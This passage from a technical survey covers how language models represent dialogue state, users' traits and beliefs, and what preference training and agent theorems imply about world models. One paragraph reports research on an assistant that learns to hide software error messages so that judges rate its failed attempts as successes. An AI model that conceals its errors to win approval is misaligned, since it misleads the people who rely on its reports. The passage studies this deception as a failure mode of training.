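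The results for inactive slots are more surprising. The probe found no sign that these slots were active, but Qwen-7B filled in the right value almost half the time when given the slot's name, so in those cases it had not lost the information. The categories are also less distinct than they appear in the table. About a third of Qwen-7B's omissions were unclear, and the proportions varied widely between models. Constraints that the model could have supplied but didn't write made up 55% of omissions for OLMo-7B and 11% for Mistral-7B.

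### Correcting the query

The last token shows which slots are active, and the transcript contains most of their values. Dokme and Heck built a controller that uses both to edit the model's query before the search. It adds a slot if the probe puts the probability that the slot is active above 70%, using the latest value that fixed text-matching rules find in the user's own messages. It proposes removing a slot if the probability is below 50%, but keeps the slot if the user's words still support it. For example, if the model leaves out the price range and the probe detects that the slot is active, the controller can find "moderately priced" in the transcript and add it.

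The researchers tested the controller with five of the models on 1,000 tasks each, using a program to play the customer. They compared it with two ways of restoring the explicit table. In one, the language model wrote out the full dialogue state before each search. In the other, a separate 60-million-parameter network trained for the purpose wrote it out.

| Method | Queries exactly right | Tasks completed | Correct queries left correct |
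|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | 27.2% | 100% |
| Model writes out the state, no examples | 35.3% | 32.8% | 50% |
| Model writes out the state, ten examples | 39.3% | 36.3% | 52% |
| Separate network writes out the state | 54.9% | 37.2% | 65% |
| Controller | 62.1% | 37.1% | 97% |
| Query built from the correct state | 98.3% | 42.3% | not measured |

The controller nearly doubled the share of exact queries, from 31.8% to 62.1%, but task success rose only from 27.2% to 37.1%. Much of the difference arises because the models completed only 42.3% of the tasks even with almost perfect queries, as the last row shows. The controller therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement that correct queries made possible. Most of the remaining failures must have another cause, such as the model's replies after the search or mistakes by the other programs in the simulation. Also, an inexact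 query sometimes returns the right restaurants, so correcting it doesn't change the result.

Only part of the controller's gain came from reading hidden states. Deleting constraints that the database could not accept would alone have raised exact queries from 31.8% to 44.5%. The probe also contributed. In a test on recorded conversations with Qwen-7B, 70.8% of queries were exact with the correct probe readings, compared with 58.6% with readings from other conversations.

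With the explicit table, the separate network led to as many completed tasks as the controller, but it also made about a third of the previously correct queries wrong. A mistaken table is harmful because it replaces the whole query, while the controller changes only selected parts.

On 4,490 turns from conversations written by people, the controller raised the share of exact queries from 16.8% to 32.6%. It had particular trouble with names. Of the 1,576 names that its text-matching rules missed, 1,014 appeared only in the assistant's messages. If the assistant suggests a restaurant and the customer answers "book it", the restaurant's name becomes part of the dialogue state without the customer writing it, so a system has to recognize such agreements as well as direct requests.

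### What a model represents about the user

A good recommendation may also depend on who the customer is. A model of the user is an internal representation of the user's characteristics, similar to the representation of player skill in Karvonen's chess models. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for one in the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They had language models write conversations with users of a particular age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. Linear probes identified these attributes with 94 to 98% accuracy.

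They then added directions from a second set of probes to the hidden states and asked the model questions whose answers might depend on the user, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 compared the answers for contrasting users, for example a man and a woman, and matched them to the right attribute 93 to 100% of the time. Some answers changed in factual content as well as style. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model originally listed both direct and connecting flights. After the experimenters added the direction for low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

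The probe results are weaker evidence than they seem. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on short sequences of words or characters from the same conversations, without using the language model at all. It scored 92 to 98%. To judge how much a probe adds to such a baseline, Garg computes

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

For a probe that detects whether translations are true, the baseline was 0.49 and the probe scored 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, $U$ is 0.94, so the probe recovers most of what the baseline misses. For the user attributes, the baseline was already close to the ceiling. The conversations had been written to reveal the attribute, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the model represents it. The interventions avoid this problem because they change the answer while the text stays the same. They show that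 the added directions affect the answers, but not that the model normally uses them when it talks to real people.

Real conversations usually give fewer clues about the user. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), linear probes for users' demographic groups beat simple baselines only in some of the later layers. Many experiments avoid this difficulty by stating the clues outright. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), for example, trained its probes on introductions that users might write about themselves.

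Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested how well probes trained on explicit clues transfer to natural conversations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an F1 of 0.99 on new examples with explicit clues but only 0.43 on natural conversations. They scored the probes on natural conversations against the model's own answers to questions about the user, which could be wrong. This is reasonable for a study of the model's representation of the user, since a mistaken representation can also affect replies.

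The researchers also trained a more direct way to read and change that representation. One copy of the model processes a conversation, and a second copy sees only a multiple-choice question about the user. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are their hidden states, the method computes

$$v = A h_1, \qquad h_2' = h_2 + B v$$

where $A$ compresses 4,096 numbers into 128 and $B$ turns those into a change to the second copy's hidden state. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, so that the second copy gives the answers that the model would give after reading the conversation. Everything the second copy knows about the user has to pass through the 128 numbers in $v$.

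For Llama-3.1-8B, changing $v$ switched the model's answer about the chosen attribute in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for direct changes to the hidden state and 13% for random changes. The method has an advantage in this test because it was trained on the same type of multiple-choice question. It also changed answers about the other attributes 37% of the time. Outside these questions, Holmov and colleagues changed whether the model refused a harmful request by altering its representation of the user's intent, without changing the request itself.

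*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for the individual units behind such inferences. In one example, the user mentions enjoying the gym and lifting heavy weights, then asks for the fact box of an imagined Wikipedia article about them. The box includes gender, which the model has to guess from those preferences.

### Beliefs and hints

Users also have beliefs, which can be wrong. If the restaurant moves Friday's booking to another branch and nobody tells the customer, the customer will go to the old address. Theory of mind is the ability to work out other people's beliefs, wishes and intentions. It seems closely related to pragmatic reasoning, working out what people mean beyond their literal words. A customer who writes "my parents hate noise" is probably asking for a quiet restaurant.

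In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use the same internal mechanisms for theory of mind (reasoning about what others think) and pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). Across 48 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, scores on tests of the two abilities had a correlation of 0.68. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, which could by itself produce such a correlation. But even after the researchers accounted for model size and type, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than scores on two general language tests did.

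They then used a method from brain research to examine the internal activity of 20 of the models. They gave the models stories about people's mental states and control stories that didn't involve mental states. In one mental-state story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer, and the question is where Tom will look first. In a control story, a printed bus schedule is out of date. The researchers found the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, at most 1% of all units, and set their activity to zero. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units whose activity differed least.

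If theory of mind and pragmatics share machinery, switching off the selected units should harm both. It did, and it did more harm than switching off the comparison units. General language scores did not clearly fall, but the researchers could not confirm their prediction that pragmatics would suffer more than general language ability. The results also depended on the stories used to select the units. Only three of the eight selections did clearly or marginally more damage than the comparison units. Units selected with stories about communication, which should be the most relevant to pragmatics, were not among those three.

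Switching off the selected units harmed entity tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. To predict where Tom will look, a model has to track both where the keys are and where Tom last saw them. The shared units may therefore track changing facts in general, including facts about what people know. General tracking would still help with conversation, but it would make the result weaker evidence for a specialized representation of other minds.

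Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models scored higher than base models on both kinds of test. But fine-tuning, like the solved problems in the fruit prompts, may only have helped the models use a representation they already had. *Lost with a Map* probed eight models that had all been fine-tuned already, so its evidence on dialogue state can't show whether pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or preference training produced the representation of the active slots. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the probing on the base versions and on copies saved after each later stage of training.

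## What a preference comparison can teach about how the world behaves

Suppose again that a judge prefers the reply "Done, a table for four on Friday at seven" to "Done, a table for two on Friday at seven". What the model can learn about restaurants from this choice depends on how the training algorithm uses it and what the judge knew when making it.

### From a choice to a change in the model

Most methods rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y_1$ and $y_2$ two possible replies, and $r(x, y)$ the reward, a number for how good the judge finds reply $y$. The probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ is

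$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every reply changes nothing.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure before introducing their own. Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with parameters $\phi$, by minimizing the average of

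$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

over all the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the reply the judge preferred and $y_l$ the one the judge rejected. They then adjust the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to reply $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for the starting model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over conversations and over replies that the model generates. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those replies. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference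 is penalized. The penalty keeps the model's replies close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate, and it makes the model less likely to give a single high-scoring answer every time.

The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal preference training therefore reweights the replies that the starting model could already give. A reply that the starting model would produce once in a million conversations needs a very large reward to become common. This is a fact about the outputs, though, and it leaves open how the network computes them. A real network also shares its parameters between conversations, so a change that fits one of them will affect replies in others.

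Rafailov and colleagues solved that equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. $Z(x)$ is the same for both replies, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

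Suppose the starting model gives the reply with "four" a probability of 2% and the reply with "two" a probability of 4%, and let $\beta$ be 0.5. Before training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. After some updates, the probabilities might be 4% and 2%. The ratios are now 2 and 1/2, so the value in the brackets is $0.5 \times 0.693 + 0.5 \times 0.693 = 0.693$. Since $\sigma(0.693)$ is 2/3, the loss has fallen to 0.405. The strength of each update is proportional to one minus the $\sigma$ value, which has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3. The pair therefore changes the model less as training shifts probability toward the reply the judge preferred.

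The loss contains four probabilities and no term for the booking, the customer or the restaurant. Both replies begin "Done, a table for", and the effects of those shared words cancel, so most of the update makes "four" more probable than "two" at that point. If the replies had differed in twenty places, the judge's one choice would have affected all twenty, whether or not the judge cared about them.

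### Counting the information

A choice between two replies carries at most one bit of information. A small model might have a vocabulary of 8,192 ($2^{13}$) tokens, so each token it learns to predict carries at most 13 bits on average. A 15-token reply could therefore supply up to 195 bits in supervised fine-tuning, but at most one bit when it is compared with another reply.

These are upper bounds, and the useful amount is lower in both cases. A token carries $-\log_2 p$ bits if the model already gave it probability $p$. If the model gave "seven" a 50% probability after "Friday at", reading it supplies one bit, not 13. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, roughly estimates that GPT-4 can store about 3 bits per training token, assuming about a trillion parameters and ten trillion training tokens. Many of those bits must concern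 wording, such as whether a waiter says "Done" or "All set", rather than restaurants themselves.

A comparison provides a full bit of information only when both outcomes are equally likely beforehand. If the reward model already predicts the judge's choice with 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time, the average falls to 0.47 bits. Inconsistent judges reduce the useful part further, because a random choice is unpredictable but nothing can be learned from it.

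The limit of one bit also applies only if the model wrote both replies. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers would like to reuse public sets of comparisons, in which the preferred reply may come from an author who knows more than the model. Raising the probability of that reply can teach the model something new, but the model is then learning from the author's text as well as the judge's preference.

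Reinforcement learning on a single final score has the same limitation. *bits per sample* points out that a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives one reward, whereas pretraining provides a signal at every token. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* estimates that each attempt provides roughly one bit of information. A result in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* fits this estimate. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In reinforcement learning experiments, it worked as well as training the whole network, even when the added set was very small.

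Even so few bits can have a large effect. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that such training works well in practice despite supplying so little information. This may be partly because one bit can select between two elaborate procedures that the network already has, such as replacing the number of guests and adding to it. But telling the model which tables each of ten thousand restaurants has would take far more bits than a realistic number of comparisons could supply.

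### What the judge believes and what the judge wants

Even when a comparison provides a full bit of information, that bit may not be about how the world behaves. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans its way through a maze with a learned transition model that wrongly lets it pass through a wall. One imagined path follows the corridors and reaches the goal in seven steps, and another goes through the wall and takes three. A judge asked which path does better at the task may choose the one through the wall because it is faster, but may choose the corridors when asked which path is more realistic. The judge knows the same facts about walls in both cases, but training on answers about success would strengthen the model's mistake, while training on answers about realism would correct it.

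Developers of chatbots usually ask judges which reply is better. That is closer to the question about success, and the answer depends on both what a judge believes and what the judge wants. Suppose one judge is 90% sure that the reply "Done, a table for four" reports a real booking, and values such a booking at 1. Another is only 45% sure but values it at 2. The reply is worth 0.9 to each of them. If the alternative reply is worth 0, both judges would choose the booking reply 71% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula, so repeating the comparison would never show which judge had supplied the labels.

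Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write the judge's belief into the formula. Leaving out a scaling constant, it becomes

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}[G(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o')}[G(s)]\Big)$$

where $o$ and $o'$ are what the judge sees of two attempts, $s$ is what may really have happened, $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability the judge gives to $s$ after seeing $o$, and $G(s)$ is how much $s$ is worth. Standard training ignores $B$. Lang and colleagues prove that, if what happens fully determines what the judge sees, even unlimited comparisons teach the system how good an attempt looks to the judge instead of how good it is. In their main example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A judge who takes the absence of errors as a sign of success will prefer the attempt that hid them,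 and the assistant learns to hide errors.

If developers know what the judge believes, they can partly correct for it. Lang and colleagues show that the comparisons then sometimes determine $G$ completely, apart from a constant. In other realistic cases, several different versions of $G$ fit every possible comparison. The labels do contain information about the judge, who is one part of the world. An assistant could learn from them to predict quite accurately when people will believe it, without learning anything more about installing software.

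### Learning transitions from judgements of realism

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested directly whether comparisons can teach a network how an environment behaves. They kept the Bradley–Terry formula and replaced the reward with the likelihood of a sequence of events under a transition model. Let $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, s_H)$ be a sequence of states and actions, and let $\hat T_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ be the probability that the model gives to the next state. Then

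$$\ell_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \log \hat T_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad P(\tau^0 \succ \tau^1) = \sigma\big(\ell_\theta(\tau^0) - \ell_\theta(\tau^1)\big)$$

This method is called dynamics learning from human feedback (DLHF). Each sequence in the experiments was a single step, so the formula reduces to $p_0/(p_0 + p_1)$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities the model gives to the two outcomes being compared. Suppose the agent walks into a wall, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to coming out on the other side and 0.3 to staying put. The formula gives a one-in-three chance that a judge will find staying put more realistic. If the judge chooses staying put, training raises its probability relative to the other outcome.

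The judge was a program, not a person. It had access to the real next state and chose whichever prediction was closer to it. The environments were small puzzles: a maze, a board of sliding tiles, Sokoban (in which the player pushes boxes onto targets) and 2048 (in which tiles merge and a new one appears at random). Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained one network from scratch on a million of these judgements and another on a thousand observed transitions. The table gives the networks' average prediction error.

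| Environment | 1,000 observed transitions | 1,000,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 10×10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Sliding tiles, 5×5 | 0.6622 | 0.0105 |
| Sokoban | 0.0198 | 0.0181 |
| 2048 | 1.2063 | 1.2024 |

Preferences can therefore create a transition model where there was none, at least in a toy world with a perfect judge. It took about a thousand comparisons to replace each observed transition. Fewer would presumably have been enough on the sliding tiles, where the million comparisons did much better than the observed transitions. The differences for Sokoban and 2048 are within the margins of error.

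An observed transition gives the network the correct next state, while a comparison shows only which of two guesses is closer to it, and both may be wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues themselves describe DLHF with an artificial judge as a diluted form of supervised learning.

Comparisons look more practical for repairing a model that is already mostly right. RENEW, the improved version of the method, uses three copies of the transition model and collects more comparisons where the copies disagree, since the model is more likely to be wrong there. It measures the disagreement again after each round of training. In the next experiment, each copy first learned from 500 observed transitions in a maze. The researchers then allowed 1,600 comparisons and measured the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly.

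| Maze | Before the comparisons | Untargeted comparisons | Targeted comparisons (RENEW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10×10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15×15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20×20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

The advantage of targeting shrinks from nearly 7 percentage points in the smallest maze to less than 2 in the largest, possibly because the same 1,600 comparisons have to cover many more squares. In Sokoban, 100,000 untargeted comparisons raised a pretrained model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while the same number of targeted ones lowered it to 0.026. But on two simple control tasks with continuous movement, untargeted comparisons gave better results in one of the two settings tested, probably because disagreement between the copies was a poorer guide to their errors there.

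These results are limited evidence about chatbots, because the judge never made a mistake and the experiment involved no language model. People would notice an agent walking through a wall, but they might struggle to say which of two nearly correct boards of 25 tiles is closer to the truth. The experiment also measured only prediction errors and did not test whether an agent that plans with the repaired model stops trying to walk through walls. The equivalent for the restaurant assistant would be to have people judge what is more likely to happen after it gives up the small table, but ordinary preference data compare replies.

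### Judges who look ahead

People may judge behaviour partly by the consequences they expect, even when nobody asks them to. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people comparing two short segments of behaviour respond to regret, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best available decisions. Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume instead that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards.

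Let $V^*(s)$ be the largest total reward that anyone could still collect from state $s$. In an environment without chance events, the regret of a segment that starts at $s_0$ and ends at $s_H$ is

$$\mathrm{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_H)\Big)$$

Suppose a delivery van is five blocks from its destination and each block it drives has a reward of −1, so $V^*(s_0)$ is −5. In one segment the van drives two blocks towards the destination, and in the other it drives two blocks away. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so a judge who looked only at the sum would be indifferent. After the first segment the van has three blocks left, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. After the second it has seven blocks left, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. If the Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in reward, it predicts that people will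 choose the first segment 98% of the time.

To compare the two accounts, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game of this kind on a 10×10 grid and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Guessing gives an average prediction loss of 0.69, or one bit per label. Summed reward lowered the loss to 0.62 and regret lowered it to 0.57, so even regret predicted only about 0.17 bits per label. The experimenters had set the true rewards themselves, so the remaining loss must come from noise and from considerations that neither formula includes.

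Other experiments suggest that people don't judge in one fixed way. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues brought people's choices closer to either account by showing them the calculated sum or regret of each segment, or by training them to use one of the two. Changing only the wording of the question also had some effect, though not in every setting. The meaning of a label therefore depends partly on the instructions, as in the maze.

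A judge can estimate regret only by looking ahead. The judge has to know where the roads lead to prefer the van that drives towards the destination, so the judge's world model influences the label before any training starts. This causes trouble when that world model is wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers that the robot go left. A learning system that knows the real grid, and assumes that the person does too, will conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

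Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a segment by

$$\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_H)$$

where $V$ is the judge's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The system learns $r$ and $V$ separately from the choices, so the mistaken belief ends up in $V$ and the goal in $r$. They simulated two judges on a 5×5 grid who had the same goal, one of whom held the false belief. After about 15,000 choices from either judge, the method recovered the shared goal fairly accurately. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same place, because $V$ then cancels.

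Researchers also disagree about which future the judge imagines. Knox and colleagues assume the judge imagines perfect decisions from then on. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) measures regret by what would follow if the system kept acting as it normally does. *SP3O* (2026) likewise assumes only that the judge understands what happens under the behaviour being judged. The difference would matter if an assistant offered to look for a restaurant table at eight but usually forgot to look, because a judge who imagined perfect decisions would still rate the offer as a good reply.

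### What reaches the trained model

If people do judge by regret, the learned score is not really a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that an algorithm designed for summed reward then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the largest total reward still available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one. A system that always takes the action with the highest advantage acts optimally without predicting anything, because the judge has already done the predicting.

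Knox and colleagues interpret the training of chatbots in the same way. Developers usually treat each reply as a separate task that ends when the judge scores it, which seems to ignore the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the judge's view of how the conversation will continue, so the same code makes more sense. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a training method similar to DPO from regret. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between the accounts largely disappear when people judge single replies. The evidence that people judge by regret comes from a delivery game, and ordinary chatbot data can't easily confirm that they do.

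The advantage conveys the judge's conclusion but not the reasons for it. Suppose that in one restaurant, an assistant that gives up a small table before it secures a larger one loses both, because another customer immediately takes the small one. In another restaurant, the same mistake leaves the user with a table but incurs a cancellation fee, which annoys them just as much. The regret is the same, so the judge makes the same choices. A model trained on those choices can learn to secure the larger table first, which is right in both restaurants, without representing either the other customer or the fee.

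The missing knowledge matters once the second restaurant drops its fee. An assistant with a transition model could work out that the order no longer makes a difference there. One that has learned only the score will still avoid giving up the small table first, until new judgements correct it. If a model already knows from pretraining how fees and cancellations work, the judgements only have to teach it to act on that knowledge. Comparisons from many situations would also help to tell the two restaurants apart, for example if some customers didn't mind paying. A theorem about competent agents addresses how far success across many tasks requires a transition model.

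## Whether training on success creates a world model or relies on one

A model can learn a single rule, such as securing the larger table before giving up the small one, without learning why it works. Handling hundreds of different tasks, each with many steps, may require more than such rules. Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can keep checking the world itself and react to what it finds. By contrast, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the choices of a sufficiently competent agent determine an approximate transition model of its environment.

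### The theorem

The environment has a finite number of states. Action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $p$ that depends on $a$, $s$ and $s'$. The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals in a fixed order, such as booking a table and then telling the customer. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as booking a table or finding another restaurant. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative.

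Two numbers describe the agent's competence. For every goal of depth at most $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best strategy would succeed 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.05, the agent must succeed at least 57% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe the choices of such an agent, for $n$ greater than 1, can calculate an estimate $\hat p$ of every transition probability $p$ with

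$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.05$, the bound at $n = 2$ is $\sqrt{0.5/0.95}$, or about 0.73. This is useless because every number between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the true probability. At $n = 101$ the bound is about 0.07, so the estimate must lie between 0.43 and 0.57.

The bound shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, for any $\delta$ below 1. Even an agent that falls far short of the best possible success rate must therefore encode an accurate model if it keeps up that level on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception in practice. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound at $n = 101$ is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

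### Reading a probability from either-or choices

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a restaurant has no table for four at seven, but the assistant can ask it to push two small tables together, and the restaurant agrees with probability 0.3. Someone gives the assistant a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press button A, make ten such requests on similar evenings, and have at most $k$ succeed, or it can press button B, make the same requests, and have more than $k$ succeed. The assistant can't influence the restaurant's answers, so its only real decision is which button to press.

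| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

An observer who raises $k$ one step at a time sees the assistant switch from B to A at $k = 3$, and estimates the probability as 3/10. The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, since the assistant would also switch at $k = 3$ if the probability were 0.33. More requests give a finer scale. Each request counts as two sub-goals, making it in the right situation and getting the required answer. The button counts as one, so a depth of 101 corresponds to 50 requests.

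A less competent assistant may switch at the wrong place. With $\delta = 0.4$ it could press A at $k = 2$, because 38% is more than 0.6 times 62%. The estimate would then be 0.2. It could not press A at $k = 1$, where the difference is too large. The observer repeats the procedure for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole transition model. The proof needs only a small set of these bets for each transition, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal.

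### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound gives no information about an agent that can only handle goals of depth 1, but that might be because the proof is too weak for such agents. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, about an agent that is perfect at reaching any goal in the next state but has no reliable ability beyond that. Its choices are consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

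For example, an assistant that can request a table by phone or by email might always phone. Phoning might succeed 90% of the time and emailing 80%, or the rates might be 9% and 8%. The two might also succeed equally often, which is the case the proof uses. If all actions have the same effects, every policy is optimal for the next state, whatever the probabilities are. We can infer from the assistant's choices that phoning is no worse than emailing, but not whether three calls will probably be enough.

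A related paper, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), also concludes that purely short-sighted goals don't require an accurate world model. It connects this to a known weakness of the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result that people often cite as proof that any successful controller must model what it controls. The weakness is that the theorem's "model" can be a policy that does the same thing in every state.

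Preference training on single replies looks much like the one-step case, because the task ends with the judge's score. If the comparison holds, the assistant can learn to write the preferred reply without learning what happens later in the conversation. This is an inference, because neither theorem is about preference training, and the match is imperfect. Writing a reply takes many steps, although each step only adds a token to the text. The agent in the theorem must be able to reach any next state it is given, while the assistant has the narrower task of pleasing the judge. The judge may also have considered how the conversation would continue, so that the assistant did not have to.

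The second theorem leaves open whether a successful one-step agent has a transition model anyway. An assistant may have one from pretraining and write better replies because of it. Verifiable rewards often come only after a long series of actions, such as finding, booking and confirming a restaurant table, so the first theorem is more relevant to them than to preferences between single replies.

### Assumptions, extensions and objections

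A restaurant assistant doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The number of possible conversations is practically unlimited, and the assistant can't see what other customers are about to book. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, but an assistant may have no way back once the customer has left for good. And the theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances, while chatbots usually pick their words partly at random.

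*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these conditions. For agents that choose at random, the result holds if $\delta$ is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin between buttons A and B always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing, so this method can't work above that limit. The bound is also weaker, at about 0.12 instead of 0.07 in the example with a probability of 0.5, $\delta = 0.05$ and 50 requests.

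Cifuentes also simplified the goals. In the original proof, "exactly three successes in ten requests" counts as 120 alternatives, one for each possible order of successes and failures. For agents that don't choose at random, goals with two alternatives are enough. Suppose a perfect agent bets on three refusals in a row rather than one acceptance, but bets on one acceptance rather than four refusals in a row. The chance of acceptance $p$ must then satisfy $(1-p)^4 \le p \le (1-p)^3$, so $p$ is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

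In the extension to agents that can't see the full state, one can, oddly, still work out the transition probabilities from an agent's choices even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Because there is no deadline, it can wander at random until the right situation comes up, and only the first choice between A and B requires knowledge of the environment. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead, a perfect agent would not need to know the underlying world.

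Verifiable rewards and human preferences differ in this respect. A program that checks the restaurant's system scores a real state, whereas a judge who reads only the conversation scores an observation. The theorem therefore gives more reason to expect knowledge of bookings from training on verifiable rewards, provided that the assistant becomes good at many such tasks.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. They prove that, for any $\delta$ below 1, an imperfect agent with a fixed policy that depends only on the current state will fail to meet that $\delta$ on some sufficiently deep goal. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which requires competence only up to a chosen depth, but it means such an agent can't keep the same $\delta$ as $n$ grows without limit.

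Their alternative is to test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. An assistant could then have accurate knowledge of how restaurants handle cancellations and very poor knowledge of deposits. For a transition that passes, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is again the true probability and $n$ is now the number of trials in the test. With 50 trials and the same values as before, this comes to about 0.025. The first part shrinks faster with more trials than the original bound does, but the second doesn't shrink at all. The published procedure also takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it can certify what an agent knows about a familiar environment but can't by itself discover how an unfamiliar one works.

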